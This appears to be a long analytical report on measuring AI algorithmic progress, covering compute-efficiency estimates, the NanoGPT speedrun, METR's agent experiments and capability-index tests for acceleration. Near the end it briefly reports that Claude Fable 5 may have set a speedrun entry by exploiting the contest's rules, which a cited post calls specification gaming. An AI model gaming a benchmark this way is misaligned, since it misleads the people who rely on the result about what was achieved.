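Frontier progress is the gain in efficiency among the models that set new records. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability. If a single number A described everyone's methods at each date, the two rates would be equal, because better methods would cut the compute needed for every level of capability by the same factor.

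In practice, catching up looks much faster. The 60-fold figure in *The Closing Window* comes from a 2025 estimate of catch-up progress by Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One likely reason for the faster rate is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model's total doesn't include the compute used for the stronger model, so the small model looks very efficient. Ho and colleagues drop distilled models from their data for this reason.

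The comparison may also pair an inefficient developer with an efficient one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach a given capability, as much as a year of catch-up progress at the fastest estimate. The paper attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold. It finds that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier.

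Ho and colleagues' central estimate rises from 6-fold to 9-fold a year when they follow the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable ones.

Catch-up progress determines how soon a small cluster of chips will be enough to train a dangerous model, so it matters to a government that wants to control such models by controlling large clusters. It is a poor guide to whether research is speeding up, because a company can catch up very quickly without discovering anything, by copying a rival's methods or training its own model on the outputs of the rival's.

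### Training a model and running it

Prices for using AI have fallen even faster. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a more than 280-fold fall over two years in the cost of running a model with the language skills of GPT-3.5, which works out to about 17-fold a year. For comparison, it cites a doubling of training efficiency every 16 months in image recognition from 2012 to 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The two measures aren't directly comparable, according to the paper.

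A lower price can come from cheaper chips, a smaller profit margin or a more efficient model. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and others, tries to isolate the effect of more efficient models by using the prices of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep margins low. According to Tadepalli, the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, adjusted for better hardware, fell 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). Raw prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

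Even the adjusted figure partly reflects factors other than research. Developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model by training a smaller one for longer than would otherwise make sense. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of about 10. A developer with more chips can therefore raise inference efficiency without any new ideas, while its training efficiency appears to fall.

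The table gives the main estimates, with 95% intervals or stated ranges in brackets except for the price-based one, where the interval is 90%.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small scale | about 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, at the compute levels of each year to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8–6.3) |
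| *The Price of Progress* | Inference, open-weight models | 3.2-fold (1.5–6.8) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole process, from task lengths | 3.5-fold (1.9–37) |
| Ho and colleagues | Whole process, most capable models | 6-fold (1–50) |
| Ho and colleagues | Whole process, most efficient models | 9-fold (3–40) |
| Ho (2026) | Whole process | 10-fold |
| Scher (2025) | Catch-up | up to 60-fold |

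The lowest figures in the table are the only ones that come from experiments on training methods.

### Which innovations mattered

Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs and measured how much individual improvements raised training efficiency. They then tried to add up these gains to match the total in the 2024 paper, which they put at 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which they changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same performance. The components included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model after each batch of text), the schedule for the size of those adjustments, and how the model tracks word order. Each improvement cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The predicted saving from multiplying all the measured gains, including the switch to the transformer,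 was 21.7-fold. Combining the improvements in one model saved only 7.9-fold, presumably because several of them fix the same problems.

Some improvements were too hard to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took figures for them from the literature. Better data raised efficiency about 3-fold, and better ways of splitting text into units raised it about 1.6-fold. A "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, raised it about 2-fold. Together with the improvements they tested, the total gain is 76-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. The 2024 paper's total is 290 times larger.

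They then repeated the comparison at different sizes. The transformer replaced the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and was the dominant design for language before 2017. At the lowest level of performance they compared, the best transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a higher level it needed 29 times less, and at the compute levels of 2017 they estimate it needed about 77 times less.

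A simple formula describes why the gap widens. Suppose that the LSTM's avoidable error falls in proportion to $T^{-p}$ as compute rises, and the transformer's falls in proportion to $T^{-q}$, with q larger than p. The transformer then matches an LSTM trained with compute T while using less compute by a factor of

$$f(T) \propto T^{\,1 - p/q}$$

For example, if p is three-quarters of q, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by 1.8, even though neither design has changed.

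Few other changes had benefits that depended on scale in this way. A modern transformer improved with compute at almost the same rate as one with four components returned to roughly their original state, so the refinements made since 2017 helped about as much at every scale. The exception was a change in how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. A 2020 paper had recommended putting most of any additional compute into size. A 2022 paper, which introduced the model Chinchilla, showed that size and text should grow together. The two rules give similar results at the small scales the 2020 paper tested but diverge at larger ones.

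Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all this to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Dividing compute between size and text as Chinchilla did | 3.7-fold |
| Everything whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically. The total gain corresponds to 2.1-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same work as 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930-fold, apparently from an earlier version.

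The 2024 paper's figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times as large as the 3,360. Better data or many small unrecorded improvements might explain the gap, but the 2024 figure may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that it is inflated about tenfold, because the models with the most compute also tended to look the most efficient.

The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the 2023 figures rest on an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude. Researchers also have far more experience scaling up transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have closed some of the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

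Data may be the more serious omission, since they ran no experiments on it. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, some of the residual is due to company spending on collecting and filtering data, and almost nothing about that spending is public.

### When growth in chips looks like growth in algorithms

A transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows with compute, so a company could show yearly efficiency gains by training the same transformer design on more chips, without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, trained with steadily growing compute, gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

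The usual formula, C = A · T, leaves no room for this. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

In this version, better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. The table compares the two formulas, starting from A = T = 10.

| | A | T | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
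| Better algorithms only | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| More chips only | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The two formulas give the same results when algorithms and chips improve together. Both improved roughly together between 2012 and 2025, so we can't tell the formulas apart from the overall trend in capability. They give different results when algorithms improve but the stock of chips stays fixed, which is the case that matters for self-sustaining acceleration. In that case, capability rises tenfold under the ordinary formula but doesn't rise under the alternative until more chips arrive.

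Under the alternative, an analyst could also credit the wrong cause. Suppose researchers have already found the better algorithms, so A is 100, but T is still 10. The company then buys ten times as many chips, which raises T to 100 and capability from 100 to 10,000. An analyst who calculates efficiency as C/T gets 10 before the purchase and 100 after it, and so reports a tenfold improvement in algorithms, although researchers discovered no new ones during that period.

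Forecasts often treat hardware, spending and algorithms as separate factors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from algorithms to get effective compute that grows about tenfold a year. On this view, if hardware and spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow threefold a year. At the other extreme, if algorithmic gains depended entirely on growing compute, capability would soon stop rising. The truth is probably in between, since refinements to the transformer help modestly at every scale.

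Cunningham and colleagues accept that Gundlach's results rule out the simple formula, but they offer another explanation for the pattern. Researchers knew that compute was growing, so they may have developed methods that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would presumably look for methods that get more out of existing chips, and progress could be much faster than the 1.5-fold a year seen in small models.

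The historical data can't refute this, because compute for leading models never stopped growing. But there is some reason to doubt it, because many university researchers have never had access to large clusters. They always had a motive to look for methods that help small models, yet the gains at small scale were modest. The next section covers a contest to train one small model as fast as possible, which more directly tests what people can find when the task doesn't grow.

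A shortage of chips may also limit the discovery of new methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps only at large scale can show little benefit in a small experiment, and might even make a small model worse. A laboratory without the compute for a large test could discard it.

### How much of the progress to credit to algorithms

METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much of that growth came from algorithms, using much the same method as Ho and colleagues.

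The paper found that, in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a 1% increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. Doubling the compute would therefore make it about 1.4 times as long. Time horizons grew much faster than the growth in compute can explain at that rate. Crediting the rest to algorithms gives the paper's figure of 3.5-fold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues don't express this as a share of progress, but Tadepalli does. In continuously compounded terms, algorithms contributed 1.27 a year and training compute, growing 4.5-fold, contributed 1.50:

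$$\frac{1.27}{1.27 + 1.50} \approx 46\%$$

With Whitfill's confidence interval, this becomes a range of 31 to 71%. Tadepalli gets 52% using the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, and 40% using the rate in the 2024 paper. Based on the "Secret Sauce" figures of 7.5-fold and 5,000-fold, shared methods account for only about a fifth of the gain on the same logarithmic scale, though this excludes improvements that individual developers kept private.

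The evidence for the three results is weaker than their narrow range, 40% to 52%, suggests. All three assume that algorithms and compute simply multiply. Whitfill's slope comes from only two model families, and much of the data consists of time horizons inferred from other benchmarks. The Llama figures were measured directly on METR's own task suite, but less carefully than usual.

Algorithmic research may itself depend on compute, so a share of 46% also doesn't mean that progress would continue at 46% of its current pace if compute stopped growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, experimental compute is the only input to this research, so halving the growth of compute eventually halves both algorithmic progress and the growth of the time horizon. With human researchers as a second input, the growth of the time horizon would still fall by about 45%.

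Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, the model predicts that an AI system able to do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes chips are the only input to research. Under that assumption AI labour can't speed up research, so the model rules out a software-driven acceleration and can't count as evidence against one.

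Compute can raise measured efficiency both by powering the experiments that lead to new methods and by increasing the gains from existing ones. If AI labour also raises efficiency, it would have to account for some of the improvement left after subtracting both effects.

### Missing data since 2024

Every residual estimate requires data on how much compute went into each model. Leading developers have largely stopped publishing these figures, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the data on training compute since 2024 as scarce and the available estimates as uncertain.

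In the earlier example, efficiency rose about 6-fold a year, assuming the 2025 model used 10²⁵ operations. If the developer had used three times as much compute, the rise would be 3.6-fold a year. An error of this size in a single model's compute could hide the small rise that a 20% gain in research effort would produce, or falsely suggest a much larger one.

It has also become less clear which compute to count. Developers now spend more compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded, and they have published little about how performance depends on that compute. They also use existing models to generate training data. If an analyst counts only pretraining compute, growth in these other uses will look like better algorithms.

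Estimates from 2026 leave the rate of efficiency improvement uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used 3-fold a year in their calculation, basing that figure on the 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others. In October, Tadepalli combined four estimates, giving half the weight to *The Price of Progress*, and got 2.5-fold a year, with a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

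Of those four, only the price-based estimate uses data from after 2023, covering April 2024 to November 2025. The broader estimates by Ho and colleagues and by Whitfill and colleagues also stop in 2025. If AI began to make a real difference to research in 2026, none of these series would show it.

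## The NanoGPT speedrun: progress measured on one fixed task

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest version of GPT-2, and must reach a fixed accuracy in predicting web text it hasn't seen. Every entry runs on eight Nvidia H100 chips, but contestants can change almost anything about how the model learns. Training took about 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024 and under two minutes by April 2026.

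The contest avoids most of the problems with estimates for frontier models. The target and the type of machine never change, so nobody has to guess how much of an improvement came from additional compute. Each record also has a date, an author and a public copy of the code. Differences between individual machines cancel out when the old and new code are timed on the same one. *Expenditure Horizon*, a study by Cunningham, Shetty, Cheng and Rush for METR (2026), gives an example in which the official record was 86.10 seconds. On one contestant's machine, the old code took 86.74 seconds and the new code took 86.22, so the maintainer took 0.52 seconds off the official time.

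The amount of work that people put into the contest does change, however.

### Two years of records

The first 77 records together made training 31 times as fast. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) sorted them by where the ideas came from. Ideas taken straight from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by a factor of 3.0, and new inventions by a factor of 1.6. Most of the first 20 records, up to January 2025, brought the code up to date with published research. After that, a third of the records came from new inventions.

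The average pace since 2024, about 6-fold a year, is therefore mostly catch-up. From January 2025 to April 2026, training time fell by 57%, or about 2-fold a year. This is some evidence that researchers can keep finding improvements when the task doesn't grow, as Cunningham and his co-authors suggested they would if the supply of chips stopped growing. Most of the gain seems to come from needing less compute. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI models to estimate how many operations each record needed, and the number fell roughly in step with training time. But contestants can tune their code to one small model and one exact target, and that tuning may not help train other models.

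The pace also changed over time. The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and then began to fall again. From July 2025 to April 2026, progress was nearly 3-fold a year. This is a break in the trend, but ten people account for 90% of the total speed-up, so the pace can change when a few volunteers gain or lose interest.

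By April 2026 the official history listed four records credited to AI systems, each with a human co-author. Hiverge's system replaced slow loops with faster library calls, and Intology's system combined two operations on the chip. These two changes each saved about 1%. Aster Lab's system improved how the code uses memory. Dualverse's system found that the software had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rates all four records as fairly shallow, but not clearly shallower than recent human records.

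METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted five such records by August. It found no clear change of slope in the speedrun or in six other data series on optimisation progress, including Stockfish, where a language model is credited with only one minor change. Contestants may also have used AI without saying so, and METR thinks this could conceivably explain the faster pace since late 2025. In the same kind of data, discoveries of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. The file-transfer program cURL, for example, had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, so a large enough effect would probably show in the optimisation data too.

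### What a 1% gain costs

To compare AI with people, METR needed to know how much human work a record takes. It interviewed two contestants who had set 25 of the 82 records between them. They estimated that six of those records took 142 hours of work for a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%.

METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed. Its estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%. The estimates were too low for the six records from the interviews, so METR raised all of them by 58%, giving about 16 hours per 1% since January 2025, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

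This figure is rough, since the 95% interval for the correction alone implies a cost of $1,600 to $3,900. Small code changes can also take a lot of work. One contestant spent 40 hours on a record for which the language model's estimate was about 7 hours. Another source of error is time not assigned to a particular record. One of the two contestants estimated spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which adds 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records. That is more than the average of 24 hours of direct work on the six records.

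The cost of a 1% gain stayed about the same while the code became twice as fast. In the research production function, this means that β is close to zero and ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and it may not hold even here. If λ were 1 and β were 0.5, the cost would have risen by 41%, and the estimates are so rough that they could miss an increase of that size.

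If the effort required really was constant, the faster pace since mid-2025 came from people putting in more hours. But the estimates would not show whether AI helped, because Claude estimated how long an engineer would need to develop each change from scratch. Its answer would be the same for a contestant who used AI to do the work in half the time.

### Six agents and $10,000 each

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent makes as much progress as people would with the same money. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

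METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each worked alone for up to five days with 32 H100 chips, and the budget covered both the model and its experiments. Training time varies by chance, so METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, which puts their horizons at zero. The other four had horizons ranging from $600 to $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest and GPT-5.5 second at $2,300.

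By the end of their runs, GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, people would have made it about 4% faster for $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's, though he described most of them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips impressed him most. He would have rejected changes that worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the model had almost reached it.

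The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon, GPT-5.5 | Horizon, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

If human work is assumed to be cheap, both horizons shrink almost to zero and the order of the two models reverses. If it is assumed to be expensive, Opus 4.8 would still have been ahead when its money ran out. The measured gains of 1% and 1.5% don't depend on the assumed cost of human work, so they are more reliable evidence of what the agents achieved.

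Each model also had only one run, and METR's error bands cover noise in the timing but not variation between runs of the same model. Experiments took 70 to 90% of most budgets, and a better setup would probably have wasted less. METR doesn't expect a better setup to change the horizons much, because the agents' progress had nearly levelled off.

### Low apples and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, propose a reason agents start fast and then level off. In their model, possible improvements are apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while a robot works more cheaply but can reach only the low ones.

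Suppose a share h of the apples is within the agent's reach. The agent finds these at a rate $p_A$ per dollar, and people find all apples at a rate $p_H$. After spending $x_A$ on agents and $x_H$ on people, the share still on the tree is

$$h\,e^{-p_A x_A - p_H x_H} + (1-h)\,e^{-p_H x_H}$$

The first term represents the low apples, which both people and the agent can pick, and the second represents the high ones. The table uses numbers chosen to resemble the result for Opus 4.8. People cut the remaining training time by about 0.4% for every $1,000 spent. The agent can cut at most 1.5% in total, but it finds those cuts quickly, at a rate of 0.63 per $1,000.

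| Budget | Cut in training time, agent alone | Cut in training time, people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| $3,300 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| $10,000 | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| $20,000 | 1.5% | 7.7% |

Running the agent twice achieves little because the second run searches the same branches. The cheapest plan is to use the agent until another dollar spent on it cuts training time no more than a dollar spent on human work, then switch to people. That point comes after about $1,400, when the agent has cut training time by 0.9%. The same cut would have cost about $2,200 in human work, so the agent saves about $800. The whole contest took an estimated $250,000 of human work.

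After the switch, people keep improving at the same percentage rate as before. A new AI model therefore produces a one-time jump, whereas in the production function with feedback, better AI permanently raises research effort. The two would be hard to tell apart in practice, because if companies release better models every few months, a series of jumps could look like a steady rise in the growth rate. Cunningham and Shetty find that the process could sustain itself if each generation of AI improves the next by more than the previous generation did, which depends on how many improvements are easy to make.

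Under the model, an agent's horizon also depends on who has already worked on the code. Record 78 already included the four improvements credited to AI, so METR's agents had fewer easy improvements left to find. Starting from older code can instead make the task too easy. When METR tried record 12, from November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed improvements from later records that it remembered from its training data.

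An agent can find more improvements in code that people have worked on less intensively than the speedrun's. Cunningham and Shetty report that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his own small language model for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept around 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, but it had not been through two years of competition among dozens of people.

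### Newer models

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, which were released in the summer of 2026 and weren't among METR's six. It used a different track of the contest, where the aim is to reach the target in the fewest training steps and contestants can change little besides the optimizer. The agents started from 3,290 steps, without internet access, and the best human entry needed 2,600. The table shows what share of that gap some of the models closed, calculated from the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

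| Model | After one day | Best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

After one day, Fable 5 had made about 2.5 times as much progress as Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's test. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day, then improved more slowly, saving another 284 over the following week or so.

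These agents were catching up with people, though, and none of them found a fundamentally new method. The strongest models tried much the same ideas as the others but tested them more carefully, for example by going back to a rejected idea after the rest of the code had changed. Prime Intellect, which builds tools for AI research agents, usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one, so its results are better than those of a typical run. It didn't estimate how much it would cost for people to make the same progress, so there is no expenditure horizon estimate for the newer models.

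Agents briefly held the record on this track. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps in May, compared with a human record of 2,990. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 used about 14,000 chip-hours between them, and people intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress. The agents could read other contestants' latest entries and mostly combined and tuned those ideas. When Prime Intellect required them to come up with new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline.

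Fable 5 may be better at this. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest to train an image classifier, Fable 5 introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the length of training. But the contest's organizers have not acknowledged Fable 5's fastest entry, and METR warns that the entry may exploit the rules.

### From the contest to a laboratory

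Some speedrun inventions work at much larger scale. Muon, an optimizer that a contestant developed in October 2024, cut training time by 21%, and the developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, later adopted it. Most record-setting techniques have no such history of use in large models, and those that help only small models would be of little use to a frontier laboratory.

The contest also suits agents unusually well because each test takes under two minutes and produces a single number. METR notes that checking a change to frontier pretraining may take millions of dollars of compute, which makes trying hundreds of small variations much harder. Work that is cheaper to check, such as making finished models run faster, is more like the speedrun.

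The performance of agents working alone may still be a poor measure of how much AI helps researchers, who mostly work with it. Researchers who choose well when to use AI should do better than either people or agents alone, though METR has also found cases where AI made people slower. METR piloted a way to measure this effect in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. It randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a training script. Because every participant had an AI model, this design can measure how much the newer model adds over the older one, but not how much people gain from using AI at all.

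## Capability indices: testing for a break in the trend

The speedrun follows one small model on one task. Testing whether AI systems in general are improving faster requires a measure that covers many skills and lasts for years. Single benchmarks don't last because models tend to go from failing a new test to nearly perfect scores within a year or two. Confirming a change of pace can easily take that long, since it requires reliable estimates of the rate of improvement before and after the change.

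### One scale for models and benchmarks

The ECI solves this by joining many benchmarks into one long series. Ho and colleagues set out the method in their Rosetta Stone paper, whose estimates of training efficiency appeared earlier. It rests on one equation:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

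Suppose a company's models gain exactly one unit of capability every year, and two benchmarks both have an α of 2. The table shows the scores.

| Year | Capability | Easy benchmark (D = 2) | Hard benchmark (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 3 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.8% | 88% |

Progress was constant throughout, but on the easy benchmark alone it would look like a burst followed by stagnation, and on the hard benchmark alone like a sudden take-off in year 4. Fitting the equation to both columns together recovers the straight line.

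C, D and α aren't known beforehand, so Ho and colleagues look for the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score, so the method depends on enough models having been tested on the same benchmarks. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it doesn't assume the steady rise in capability over time.

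The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The published index (ECI) is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. If the Sonnet score refers to the June 2024 version, one unit on the paper's scale is worth about 24 ECI points.

A test for acceleration uses the ratio between two slopes, which doesn't depend on the unit but does change if one end of the scale is stretched. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A straight line on the ECI could therefore bend on another equally defensible scale. Capability scores do rise roughly in line with the logarithm of METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85), which is some reassurance because METR constructs that measure quite differently.

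The index is also least certain for the most recent models. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so the difficulty of those benchmarks is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated it. Yet these benchmarks distinguish the latest models, and a new acceleration would show up in them first.

### A test on invented data

Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a sudden speed-up. They simulated capability rising at a constant rate until some date and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks got harder at a constant rate. They generated noisy scores from this simulation, estimated capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models. The date of the bend was estimated as part of the fit. They counted the bend as an acceleration if the slope after it was steeper than the slope before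 it by a set factor.

When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the test detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The test often gives false alarms. In simulations where the pace of progress never changed, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled. In 100 such situations, a test that never misses a real doubling would give 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so an alarm should raise the analyst's estimate to only 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating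 an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

Real data are harder to interpret than these simulations. The simulated scores come from the same equation that the fit assumes, with a single capability for each model, but real developers specialise. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than the equation predicts and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. A company that starts to work on the skills the index covers will therefore seem to speed up. Real benchmarks also arrive irregularly, and testers often run different models with different software and different amounts of compute. A sudden doubling is also easier to detect than a gradual change. If AI helps research a little more with each new model, the trend line bends gradually and has no single break date.

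A small gain would not show up in the index. In the earlier illustration, a 20% boost to research effort initially made efficiency grow about 9.5% faster. By the paper's estimates, better algorithms account for a little over half of frontier progress, about 0.3 of 0.55 units a year. The boost would then speed up capability growth by about 5%, adding less than one ECI point over a year. That is smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's score for Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of November 2025, which is 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

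### The break of 2024

Ho and colleagues also applied their procedure to the real data and found a break in the trend in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 afterwards. This was 1.95 times as fast, just below the twofold increase they had set as the threshold for an alarm. Using a series extended back to December 2021, Epoch AI finds that capability rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. It advises caution about scores from before 2023, which cover nearly half of the earlier period.

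A line with one bend may be the wrong shape for these data. Epoch AI compared how well several curves predicted data that had not been used to fit them. On three of four measures of progress, including the ECI, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

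A jump in capability could explain why the bend comes five months before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The fitted line can change slope but can't jump, so it can reach the higher level only by turning upwards early. Suppose capability rises by 8 points a year until September, jumps by 3 points, and then rises by 15 points a year. The line would bend 3/(15 − 8) of a year before the jump, which is about five months.

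Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with reasoning models and growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. These are largely the same change, since developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Spending may also have contributed, because companies could multiply the compute for this kind of training from a small base, and reasoning models use more compute for each answer. The choice of benchmarks could exaggerate the break. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, where reasoning models should gain the most. *General capability* makes the broader objection that benchmarks are "endogenous", meaning that they depend on the models they are supposed to measure. All of this happened within about a year, and the index can't show how much each cause contributed.

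The timing is evidence against AI research agents as the cause of the speedup. Models released in the spring of 2024 were based on research from 2023 and early 2024, when GPT-4 was about the best AI assistant available to researchers. The paper's formula for converting capability into time horizons gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes, measured by how long the tasks take a person. GPT-4 could help with a short piece of code, but it could hardly have run research projects. The pace of AI progress can evidently almost double without much help from AI, so a later doubling would not prove that there is a feedback loop either.

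The index's growth rate showed little further change up to September 2026. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the score rose by about 16 points a year.

The pace is erratic over shorter periods. OpenAI's o1 scored six points more than o1-mini, released three months earlier, a pace of 23 points a year. Over the next three and a half months, the record rose by only two points, a pace of 7 a year. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174. The pace from GPT-5 to that model is about 19 points a year, so one release changed the estimate by a fifth.

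METR's time horizons show a similar break. Their doubling time seems to have shortened from seven months to about four in 2024, while Epoch AI's analysis gives a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting that October. By April 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 17 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR would therefore struggle to measure a further speed-up in 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

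### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic can test its models long before releasing them, and it has committed to watching for a speed-up. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. In practice, the company asks whether AI has made its progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, on a sustained basis. It measures the pace with the AECI, its own version of the ECI.

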